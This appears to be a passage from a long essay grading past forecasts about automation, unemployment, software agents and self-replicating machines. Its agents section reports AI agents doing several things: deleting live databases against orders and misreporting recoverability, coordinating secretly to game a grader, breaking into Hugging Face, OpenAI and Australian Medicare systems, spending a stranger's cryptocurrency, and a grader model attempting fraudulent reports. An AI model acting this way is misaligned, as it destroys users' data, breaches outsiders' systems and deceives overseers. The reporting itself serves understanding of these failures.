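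*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, called a task routine if a programmer could write out every step as a rule. It argued that computers would replace people in routine work, whether mental, like bookkeeping, or manual, like repetitive assembly. Computers would make people more productive at tasks that nobody knew how to reduce to rules, such as diagnosing illness, persuading customers and writing legal briefs. They would have little effect on cleaning or driving a truck, which require people to respond to changing surroundings. Using American employment data from 1960 to 1998 and official ratings of what each occupation involved, the economists found that industries that adopted computers faster also moved away from routine tasks faster.

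Moravec and the three economists agreed that clerks' jobs were in danger and cleaners' jobs were fairly safe, but they disagreed about professionals. The economists' boundary between work that computers could and couldn't do depended on programmers having to state the rules, so it became much less secure when deep learning allowed programs to learn skills from examples.

### Mass unemployment

The United States had about 117 million payroll jobs in 1995 and more than 155 million in 2025, and the number of jobs grew faster than the population. Unemployment reached 10% after the financial crisis and almost 15% early in the pandemic, but fell back both times. It was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

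Rifkin distrusted the official unemployment rate because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for jobs and counts anyone with a few hours' work as employed. When he spoke to Harris, the official rate was 5.4%, and he put the real one at 13.5%. But people who have given up looking still lower the share of the population with jobs, which was about 80% among Americans aged 25 to 54 in both 1995 and 2025. Rifkin had noticed a real problem among men, whose participation in the labor force has been falling since the 1950s, but it has not grown into the collapse he expected.

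The dated predictions, and Hanson's undated one, come out as follows:

| Prediction | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rifkin: tellers, secretaries and clerks mostly gone | About 2001 | Did not materialize |
| Rifkin: factory workers virtually gone worldwide | 2020 | Did not materialize; the United States alone had about 12 million manufacturing jobs |
| Brain: five million retail jobs lost | 2016 | Did not materialize; retail employment rose slightly |
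| Brain: airlines replace pilots | "As early as 2015" | Pending, because the wording sets no deadline |
| Vinge: true technological unemployment | 2030 | Pending |
| Brain: over half of workers unemployed | 2055 | Pending |
| Hanson: copied minds push wages down | None | Pending; nobody has uploaded a brain |

Every prediction of massive job losses whose deadline has passed was wrong. Rifkin correctly predicted that factory work would decline, but he wrongly expected it to fall almost to zero. He quoted the management writer Peter Drucker's estimate that 12% of American workers would be on the factory floor in ten years, and by 2006 manufacturing's share of payroll jobs was closer to 10%.

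### Particular occupations

Bank tellers show why Rifkin's shorter deadline failed. James Bessen found in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that cash machines reduced the number of tellers a typical city branch needed from about 20 to 13. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time selling other services. The total number of tellers did not fall until around 2010, as customers moved to online banking and had less reason to visit a branch. About 350,000 tellers remain.

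Rifkin's claim about particular occupations came partly true. Telephone operators and typists have nearly vanished, and many other occupations on his list have shrunk, though this took decades. Machines took over the tasks he named, but he underestimated how often employers would find other work for the same people.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made the best estimate of the damage from industrial robots. They compared 722 US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 that differed in their exposure to robots. Areas with many car plants, for example, were far more exposed than areas with many offices. A simple comparison could mislead, because a struggling company might buy robots and cut jobs for the same reason, so they predicted each area's exposure from how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in five European countries.

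For every additional robot per thousand workers, the share of Americans with a job fell by 0.2 percentage points and wages fell by 0.42%. The number of robots rose by about that much over the period, which implies a loss of roughly 400,000 jobs, or about three per robot. The national figure is less certain than the local ones because it relies on a model of how cheaper goods from one area benefit the others. New tasks did not make up for the loss, but it was small compared with the more than five million jobs that American manufacturing lost in the 2000s. Competition from Chinese imports caused considerably more of those losses than robots did. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that new service jobs in Germany fully offset the factory jobs lost to robots.

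### AI and hiring

Companies sometimes say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people every month. The count also varies widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

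Such counts depend on what companies choose to announce. An executive may blame AI for cuts that have more to do with weak sales, because blaming AI sounds more forward-looking. A company that quietly stops replacing people who leave won't appear in the count. Goldman, using its own model, estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

The larger estimates include jobs that were never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than expected. The researchers projected about 33.4 million such jobs from the 2005 to 2019 trend and compared that with the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.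 More than half of the 1.5 million is therefore expected growth that did not happen, and the size of that part depends on how long the old trend would have lasted.

The most closely watched study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. It compares occupations heavily exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. It finds no widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated where AI does people's tasks for them instead of helping them.

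The 19% gap measures how far employment in the two groups has moved apart, not the share of jobs lost. Suppose programming and nursing each employ 100 young people, and eight who would have become programmers become nurses instead. There are now 92 programmers and 108 nurses. That gap of about 15% matters to a young programmer, but nobody is out of work.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Jobs that a company never advertised are harder to trace than layoffs, which have a date and somebody who ordered them. Researchers have to estimate how many people the company would have hired without AI. The timing makes this especially difficult. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly and technology companies were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring spree. A software company might have used AI, faced higher borrowing costs and had too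 many programmers, all at once.

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the ADP study's findings to interest rates, while other critics blamed overhiring or remote work. Brynjolfsson replied, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." In the revised study, the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers call their results early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

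A further difficulty is that employment has fallen slightly more since December 2019 among young people without degrees than among young graduates, although those without degrees are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI (Tedeschi, 2026, *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*). Tedeschi thinks that working from home contributes meaningfully to the graduates' troubles, and it is plausible that managers hire fewer beginners when they can't easily train them in person.

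*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's household survey to test directly whether unemployment rose among recent graduates. It compares June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, with earlier summers. It also compares recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. It finds no significant rise in unemployment on any of these comparisons, even when it includes graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

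This result and the ADP study could both be right. Graduates who fail to get programming jobs may take other work, perhaps at lower pay, and never show up as unemployed. The household survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in a few occupations, though nobody has measured well by how much. That would still be far from what Rifkin or Brain described.

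Job losses from automation may become easier to see in a downturn. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, according to Goldman's economists, companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, projects that the United States could still create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. That would be hard on many of them, but it would not be mass unemployment.

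### The order of replacement

Robots replaced welders and painters in car factories long before software threatened lawyers. This seemed to contradict Moravec, but the robots barely needed to see, because engineers had arranged the factories so that each part arrived in the same place every time. Outside such places, people kept most of the physical work. From the 1980s until the late 2010s, the job market fitted the account of Autor, Levy and Murnane quite well. Routine office and factory work declined as a share of employment, while professional and hands-on service jobs grew.

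Generative AI has since shifted the pressure toward the jobs that Moravec's observation suggests are at risk. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Three of the four involve work that the economists of 2003 expected computers to support. Meanwhile, construction jobs connected with data centers are 319,000 above their normal trend, so AI has so far increased demand for electricians and steelworkers.

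The prediction about which jobs machines would affect first came partly true. Moravec and Pinker were right that educated office workers would face pressure from automation before gardeners and cooks. Pinker was less accurate about receptionists, since software can now handle the conversation that largely makes up their work. The professions he thought were in danger also still employ plenty of people. Whether a machine replaces a worker depends on more than what the machine can do. Autopilots handle most of an airliner's flight, but regulators still require two pilots on board because passengers' lives depend on what happens in a rare emergency.

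Brain got the order of job losses largely backward. He expected restaurants, shops and building sites to lose huge numbers of workers once machines could see. Computer vision did improve enormously within the 20 years he allowed, but jobs such as cleaning a sink also require hands, which have proved harder to build than he assumed. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree began selling a humanoid robot for about $6,000, well below the price Brain predicted for 2030. The robot could do cartwheels but couldn't do the restaurant cleaning he expected.

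## Software agents on networks

In the early 1990s, many researchers expected software to act for people long before robots did, because a program can work on files, messages or prices without a physical body. They used the term "software agent" for a program that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps and acts on other computer systems. Critics worried about what agents would do with this freedom. For more than twenty years, both the hopes and the worries looked mistaken, because hardly anyone used an agent that could do much good or harm.

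### The promise

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab made the best-known case for agents. Computer users at the time had to start every task and watch every event. In a 1994 article archived by Elon University, Maes argued that this would have to change as untrained people began using the networks. She expected users to control their computers less closely and delegate many tasks, according to MIT News. By 1995 she was calling agents "the only solution" to the complexity of the online world, and doubted that better interfaces would be enough.

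Maes's agents learned by watching their users. A mail agent recorded what its user did with each message, compared new messages with old ones, and predicted what the user would do next. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent acted by itself when its confidence was above the higher threshold, only made a suggestion when it was between the two, and did nothing when it was below the lower one. A cautious user could start with suggestions and let the agent act by itself later. Maes told *Wired* in 1995 that her mail agent would probably become a product within two years, a forecast that Elon University also preserves.

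Jaron Lanier thought that people made themselves stupid to make agents look smart, but he also had practical objections. In *My Problem with Agents*, he wrote that if people saw the world through agents, advertising would become "the art of controlling agents". He predicted "counter-agent agencies" that would learn how agents made their choices and present their clients' products to appeal to them, as flowers attract bees. Anyone without this inside knowledge would become invisible. He found this tolerable for music but alarming for medicine or a child's education. He distrusted outsiders who wanted to influence the agents' choices, but did not accuse the companies that made the agents of rigging them.

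### An order to free disk space

An agent that nobody had tampered with could still do damage by obeying its user. Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots must not harm people even when ordered to. In its hypothetical example, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without copying them to tape.

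Weld and Etzioni proposed giving agents two kinds of standing rule:

- **Dont-disturb** names a condition that the agent must never make false, even to carry out a direct order. For the disk, the condition could be that every document is either on tape or still on the disk.
- **Restore** names a condition that the agent may break while it works but should put right before it finishes. For example, it should compress again any file it had to uncompress. A direct order overrides this rule.

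Both rules apply relative to the state of the world when the order arrives, so the agent doesn't have to fix what was already wrong. This keeps the rules from contradicting each other, since an agent can always satisfy all the dont-disturb rules by doing nothing.

Before adding a step to its plan, the agent checks whether any effect of that step would break a dont-disturb rule. Suppose it is considering deleting a document called paper.tex, which nobody has backed up. It has four possible responses:

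1. **Disavow.** If the file was already missing at the start, the agent isn't responsible and can go ahead. But the file is there.
2. **Confront.** If the step does harm only in certain circumstances, the agent can make sure they don't arise. But deleting a file always removes it.
3. **Evade.** The agent can add another step that prevents the violation, in this case copying the file to tape first.
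4. **Refuse.** The agent can drop the step and look for another way to free the space.

So the agent either backs up the document before deleting it or leaves it alone. The check takes little computation, because the agent only has to compare a list of effects with a list of rules.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions, which Weld and Etzioni acknowledged. The agent must know everything relevant about the starting state, nothing else may change the world while it works, and every action must have completely predictable effects. Someone must also think of each harm in advance. The rules cannot handle trade-offs either, such as how many eggs to break when making an omelet, an example from the paper.

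Cleanup can also fail, because the agent plans it only after finding a way to reach its goal. If the chosen method leaves a mess that can't be undone, the agent gives up on cleaning up that mess, even if another method would have left none. Weld and Etzioni were most doubtful about the part of Asimov's law that forbids harm through inaction. An agent that took this seriously might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers.

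"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, offered its safety rules for software agents as an illustration. It predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was some credible way to make them safe.

### Why the first agents failed

Customers rejected the early software agents and assistants. Microsoft launched Bob, a program with cartoon helpers, in 1995 and dropped it within about a year. Apple gave up the Newton, its handheld computer, in 1998. The start-up General Magic designed a language for agents that would travel across networks and carry out tasks for their owners, but AT&T closed the service built on it in 1996, after two years. Pattie Maes co-founded Firefly, whose software recommended music. Microsoft bought the company in 1998 and soon shut it down. No mail agent of the kind Maes described had caught on by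 the date she had set.

The main problem was that agents couldn't interpret web pages, which were written for people. Programmers had to write separate code for each site an agent visited, and the code broke whenever the site changed its layout. Sellers also had little reason to cooperate. When Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, which compared CD prices, several online shops blocked it. Meanwhile, search engines and the shops' own recommendations did much of what agents were meant to do, without users having to delegate anything. Weld and Etzioni's warning applied to almost nothing in use, since a spam filter can lose an important message but can't wipe a disk.

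### Agents that set prices

Agents did better in markets, where they needed to read only numbers. Jeffrey Kephart and colleagues at IBM expected billions of agents to trade with each other one day, and simulated what might happen. In the market described in *Dynamic Pricing by Software Agents* (2000), some buyers choose a seller at random, while others use a comparison program and pick the cheapest. Each seller's agent sets whatever price would earn the most if its rivals' prices stayed as they were. The result is a cycle:

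1. The agents undercut each other slightly to win the bargain hunters.
2. Prices fall until the bargain hunters are hardly worth having.
3. One agent gives up on them and charges the most that the other buyers will pay.
4. Its rivals jump to just below that price, and the undercutting starts again.

Nobody programmed the cycle into any of the agents. A group of cruder agents, each of which kept moving its price in one direction as long as profits rose, produced the opposite problem, with prices drifting up to nearly what a monopolist would charge.

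The clearest example of unplanned interaction between programs came on May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within an hour. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day at its lowest. According to the regulators' joint report, a fund company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to a share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast-trading programs bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

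An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the spiral, and most share prices had recovered by about three o'clock. Economists still argue over the causes. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on that day. But the selling program is a good example of the literal obedience that Weld and Etzioni described, because its owner surely cared about the price but had not programmed it to take price into account.

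In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the rival's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule would have been harmless on its own, but together they raised both prices by about 27 percent each round, until one copy was listed at more than $23 million.

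Lasting high prices are more worrying than absurd ones that somebody notices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simulated sellers learn prices by trial and error, with no way to communicate. Profits usually rose most of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one seller cut its price, the other did too for a while, and then both raised their prices again, which made undercutting unprofitable. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more than most real markets would allow. But in 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents built on language models reached high prices much faster.

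Evidence from real markets is thinner. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted pricing software. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in pricing, so the result is only suggestive. Leon Musolff found that Amazon sellers' programs undercut each other and then raised prices to get rivals to raise theirs, which is close to the cycle in Kephart's simulation.

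### Agents that destroyed data

Language models can read pages written for people and write commands that operate other software. These abilities removed the obstacle that had stopped Maes's agents. By 2025, companies were selling agents that edited files and ran programs on customers' systems.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Although he had told it to make no more changes, it deleted his live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

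There were many more such accidents in 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. The closest match to the 1994 example is in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. That agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes the reported loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. It is hard to know how common such losses are. The security company Cyera counts 188 cases of agents doing damage with no attacker involved, but it sells protection against such damage.

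The accidents show how much Weld and Etzioni's assumptions matter. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that an agent destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test copy, and that backups restored only part of the data. A rule against deleting live data would not have helped, because the agent had misidentified the database. Lemkin's order to change nothing was a dont-disturb rule in plain English. The planning program in the 1994 design could not add a forbidden step, but a language model treats such an order as more text to take into account, and usually but not always follows it. Limited access rights and backups that the agent cannot reach are more dependable, because they work even when the agent is wrong.

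*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR found that 25 of these cases involved some deception as well as overreach. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught every case. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases.

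### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident began in July 2026 as a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a virtual computer without internet access, but all of them could fetch software from a shared internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training had been using this service since May to leave each other notes. Some staff noticed in late May. The leaders who dealt with a failure of the service in early July didn't understand what the notes meant, and their repairs erased them by accident.

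Testing resumed, and on July 8 an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They soon found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got their answers. Hundreds tried to fool it, and one agent handed out assignments to the others.

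On July 11 this project led them to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. They got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Other agents then broke into OpenAI's research systems, and a security alert exposed them on July 19. The agents gained nothing from all this work, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

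OpenAI gives several reasons for the behavior. Its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which made later cheating more likely. The agents seldom gave up, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Training some agents to work in teams had probably taught others to look for partners where none were intended. The agents also followed each other's instructions too readily. One wrote that it should not harm outside systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO". Some agents refused to join and wrote that the attack was clearly unethical.

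OpenAI also left the agents unwatched during these tests, although it had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that the programs would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

The agents' actions are better established than their motives. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but they relied on AI programs to read most of the material and said these programs were often unreliable. They covered only about a week of events, and checking OpenAI's account was outside their remit. The two reports also differ in emphasis. OpenAI calls the search for answers online a primary driver of the incident, while METR found that the agents mostly wanted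 to learn how the grader worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that the agents, which were trying to deceive an automatic grader, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

### A research task in Australia

Unlike the Hugging Face agents, which had instructions to break into something, an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website on June 19 had been asked to research spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public files. Investigators had found no evidence that it reached personal information (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

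OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of runs, but did not tell the agency responsible until September 10. It wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody saw the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The delay was typical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one, an agent got around a government site's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, though the question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its reasoning. Another agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the wallet was public and anyone could steal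 the money. It called the money "effectively abandoned" only later, when it reconsidered whether this was ethical. In October a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to file fraudulent reports on its findings.

Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's explanation that when a scoring program fails to detect an agent's cheating, it rewards the agent anyway, which makes the agent more likely to cheat the same way again. This fits the hospital case, where an automatic grader marked some of the agent's responses correct.

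The count of 19 depends on disclosure as well as misbehavior. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned agent activity by September 26. A company that publishes nothing has a count of zero. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not have covered these events.

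### Grading the warnings

| Warning | Mechanism | Actor | Harm | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents carry out orders destructively (Weld and Etzioni) | Materialized | Materialized | Materialized | None given |
| Outsiders steer people's agents (Lanier) | Materialized | Materialized | Materialized in part | None given |
| Agents interact in ways nobody planned (Kephart and colleagues) | Materialized | Materialized | Materialized in part | None given |

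The counter-agent agencies Lanier predicted now exist. Marketing firms sell advice on getting chatbots to recommend a product, and researchers have shown that instructions hidden in a web page can hijack an agent that reads it. It is less clear that businesses without such help have become invisible. The harm from interacting agents has been limited so far. Stock prices mostly recovered after the 2010 crash, though nobody knows how much pricing software costs shoppers.

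None of the writers said when the harm would occur, which is a serious weakness. A company that followed Weld and Etzioni's advice in 1994 would have spent about thirty years guarding against accidents that hardly ever happened.

The agents Weld and Etzioni had in mind followed rules that programmers had written, and deleted documents because no rule mentioned the documents' value. The agents that finally caused the accidents learn from examples and rewards, and some of them wrote down the objection to an action before taking it. Adding more rules about what matters will not fix that problem. It is harder to say what such behavior implies about machines' goals, a question more relevant to Omohundro's chess robot than to the full-disk example.

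Weld and Etzioni predicted that society would reject unsafe agents, but so far it has not. Nobody has found a reliable way to make agents safe, yet companies still sell them and customers still give them access to live systems. The Medicare breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, but such a law would regulate agents rather than ban them.

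## Self-replication

A machine that copies itself can repeat its damage in thousands of places without anyone building or sending the later copies. Joy thought self-replication was the most dangerous trait shared by robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines. He contrasted them with a bomb, which "is blown up only once".

The fear of self-replicating machines is older than computers. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces it to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler speculated about machines that reproduce. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall imagined a machine that made others like itself. If the offspring varied slightly, he reasoned, those best at finding fuel would last longest, and the machines would evolve by natural selection. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, rebellious robots surround the humans in a factory, and the humans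 have only the formula for making more robots to bargain with.

Self-replication removes most of the usual limits on a dangerous machine. The maker has to pay for only the first machine, and destroying it achieves little, because any surviving copy can keep replicating. If the copies also vary, as Marshall imagined, the ones that spread best will become common, regardless of what the maker intended.

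### Drexler's arithmetic

Eric Drexler put numbers on the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He described an "assembler", a machine smaller than a living cell that builds things by moving molecules into place with a tiny arm, following instructions on a tape. His sums go like this:

1. The machine contains about a billion atoms, a generous allowance for its arms, tape reader and computer.
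2. It places a million atoms a second, so it needs 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself. A fast-growing bacterium takes about as long.
3. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which leaves time for 36 rounds of copying.
4. If only the first machine did the copying, there would be 36 new ones. But every copy makes copies too, so the total doubles each round and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

The machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. In theory they would outweigh the Earth within two days, though Drexler pointed out that their bottle of chemicals would run out long before that. He worried more about replicators that could survive outdoors and consume almost anything. In this grey goo scenario, they could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

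### What slows the doubling

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out how fast grey goo could really spread. Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, started with a machine that copies itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's. If nothing held it back, its descendants would consume all life on Earth in about two hours. Several things would hold it back:

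- **Distance.** Machines drifting on the wind would take about a month to spread around the world from one place. This would not stop a determined attacker, who could release them at 10,000 sites and cut the time to six hours.
- **Materials.** The designs of the time used elements that are scarce in living things. Waiting for enough sulfur could make copying up to 41 times slower.
- **Energy.** Building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would take about 100 megajoules, but a kilogram of wood holds only 19. The machines might therefore be unable to convert everything they ate.
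- **Heat.** All this energy ends up as heat. If the machines kept the Earth's average temperature below 27°C, they would have to slow down after converting just 0.001% of living matter, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months.
- **Errors.** Machines that ran hotter would make more mistakes. In one example, a sensor that misreads 0.2% of the time at room temperature misreads 16% of the time at about 730°C.

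Heat was the tightest limit on how fast the goo could spread. If it warmed the planet by only 4°C, roughly the amount climate monitoring would detect at once, it would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Freitas concluded that people who kept watch would have time to respond. He also thought machines able to eat every kind of living thing would take a long, deliberate effort to design, whereas Joy feared they could come from "a simple laboratory accident".

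Peter McCluskey found a gap in the heat argument. Instead of quickly turning all living matter into machines, the goo could cut much of it into small pieces, which would presumably take far less energy. Freitas's 20 months is therefore a limit on how fast the goo could consume all living matter, but it might kill living things sooner.

### Joy's four claims

Joy reread *Engines of Creation* in 1999 and judged the dangers greater than Drexler had. His essay makes four claims about copying, and they differ in how firmly he committed himself:

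- **Assemblers.** The "enabling breakthrough to assemblers" seemed "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by about 2020. Joy did not say when assemblers themselves would follow.
- **Plagues.** Genetic engineering gives people the power to create a "White Plague", through war, terrorism or accident. The name comes from a Frank Herbert novel in which a grieving biologist releases a disease. Joy gave no date.
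- **Robots.** Computing power might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. After that it would be "only a small step" to robots that make evolved copies of themselves.
- **Computer networks.** Copying there "can be a nuisance", but at worst it disables a machine or takes down a network. The other three kinds of copying risked "substantial damage in the physical world".

Joy had worked on computer networking for much of the previous 25 years, so he knew more about the fourth subject than about the other three.

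### Smalley against Drexler

Grey goo requires an assembler, and Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought nobody could build one. "The simple answer is never," he wrote in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in 2001. To put one atom in the right place, a machine must also control the atoms around it, and Smalley supposed that it would need an arm for each. He argued that arms made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space where the reaction takes place, which is about a nanometer wide. He also argued that the arms would be too sticky, because atoms would often cling to them instead of coming off.

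*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed the atom-handling "fingers" that Smalley had criticized. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, much as enzymes and ribosomes do in cells. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern technology. He asked what chemistry the machines would use if they worked without water.

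Drexler answered that a tiny factory with conveyors and positioning devices would hold each molecule at the right angle and keep it away from anything else it might react with. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love, and that probably very few reactions would work reliably. He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

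Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections were weak. Ribosomes build complicated molecules without fingers, and as Freitas and Merkle point out, both objections are to mechanical chemistry and have nothing to do with copying. Smalley's question about chemistry was much better. Drexler had detailed calculations but no working machine, and nobody has since demonstrated anything like the range of reactions his factories would need.

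Drexler also conceded in these letters that his factories, though able to make more factories, would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology developed this point in a paper, which was announced in the news release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). They argued that a factory fixed to a desk, unable to move around or feed on its surroundings, could be as productive as free-living replicators and far safer. Runaway replicators were still physically possible, but manufacturers had no reason to make them. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit such replicators anyway, but worried more about the weapons that desktop factories could produce.

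The following month, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the government. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-copying nanomachines were possible, and little interest in developing them. They recommended more attention to the safety of ordinary nanoparticles, which had also worried the ETC Group when it called for a moratorium. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) likewise described grey goo as "probably wide of the mark". By the end of 2004, Eric Drexler, who had first warned about grey goo, and his critics largely agreed that it was a distraction, but still disagreed about whether assemblers were possible.

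### Machines

No molecular assembler exists, and nobody has made the breakthrough Joy expected by 2020, so this claim did not come true. Physicists had persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might never work, but he changed his mind in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy expected these circuits to become "enormously lucrative within this decade" and to attract investment to the rest of nanotechnology. But chipmakers kept improving silicon, and the money he was counting on went into that instead.

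The closest existing devices are still far from an assembler. In 2017 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecule with a movable arm that could make any of four products, but chemists had to add the right ingredients at each stage. On a larger scale, the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing the RepRap, a desktop 3D printer, in 2005. It prints many of its own plastic parts, but its owner still has to buy the motors and electronics and put the machine together.

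Joy's claim about robots can't be tested yet, because he expected intelligent robots around 2030 at the earliest. But he seriously underestimated the difficulty of getting from an intelligent robot to one that copies itself when he called it "only a small step". Factory robots already help build other robots, but the chips, motors and metals come from thousands of other companies. To copy itself without human help, an intelligent robot would need to replace much of that supply chain as well as understand its own design.

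### Organisms

Bacteria and viruses already copy themselves, so anyone who wants to misuse them does not have to build a self-replicator, the hardest part of Drexler's project. Still, no one has shown that the plague Joy feared has happened. He thought that knowledge alone could cause mass destruction, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. Joy set no deadline, so his claim remains unresolved.

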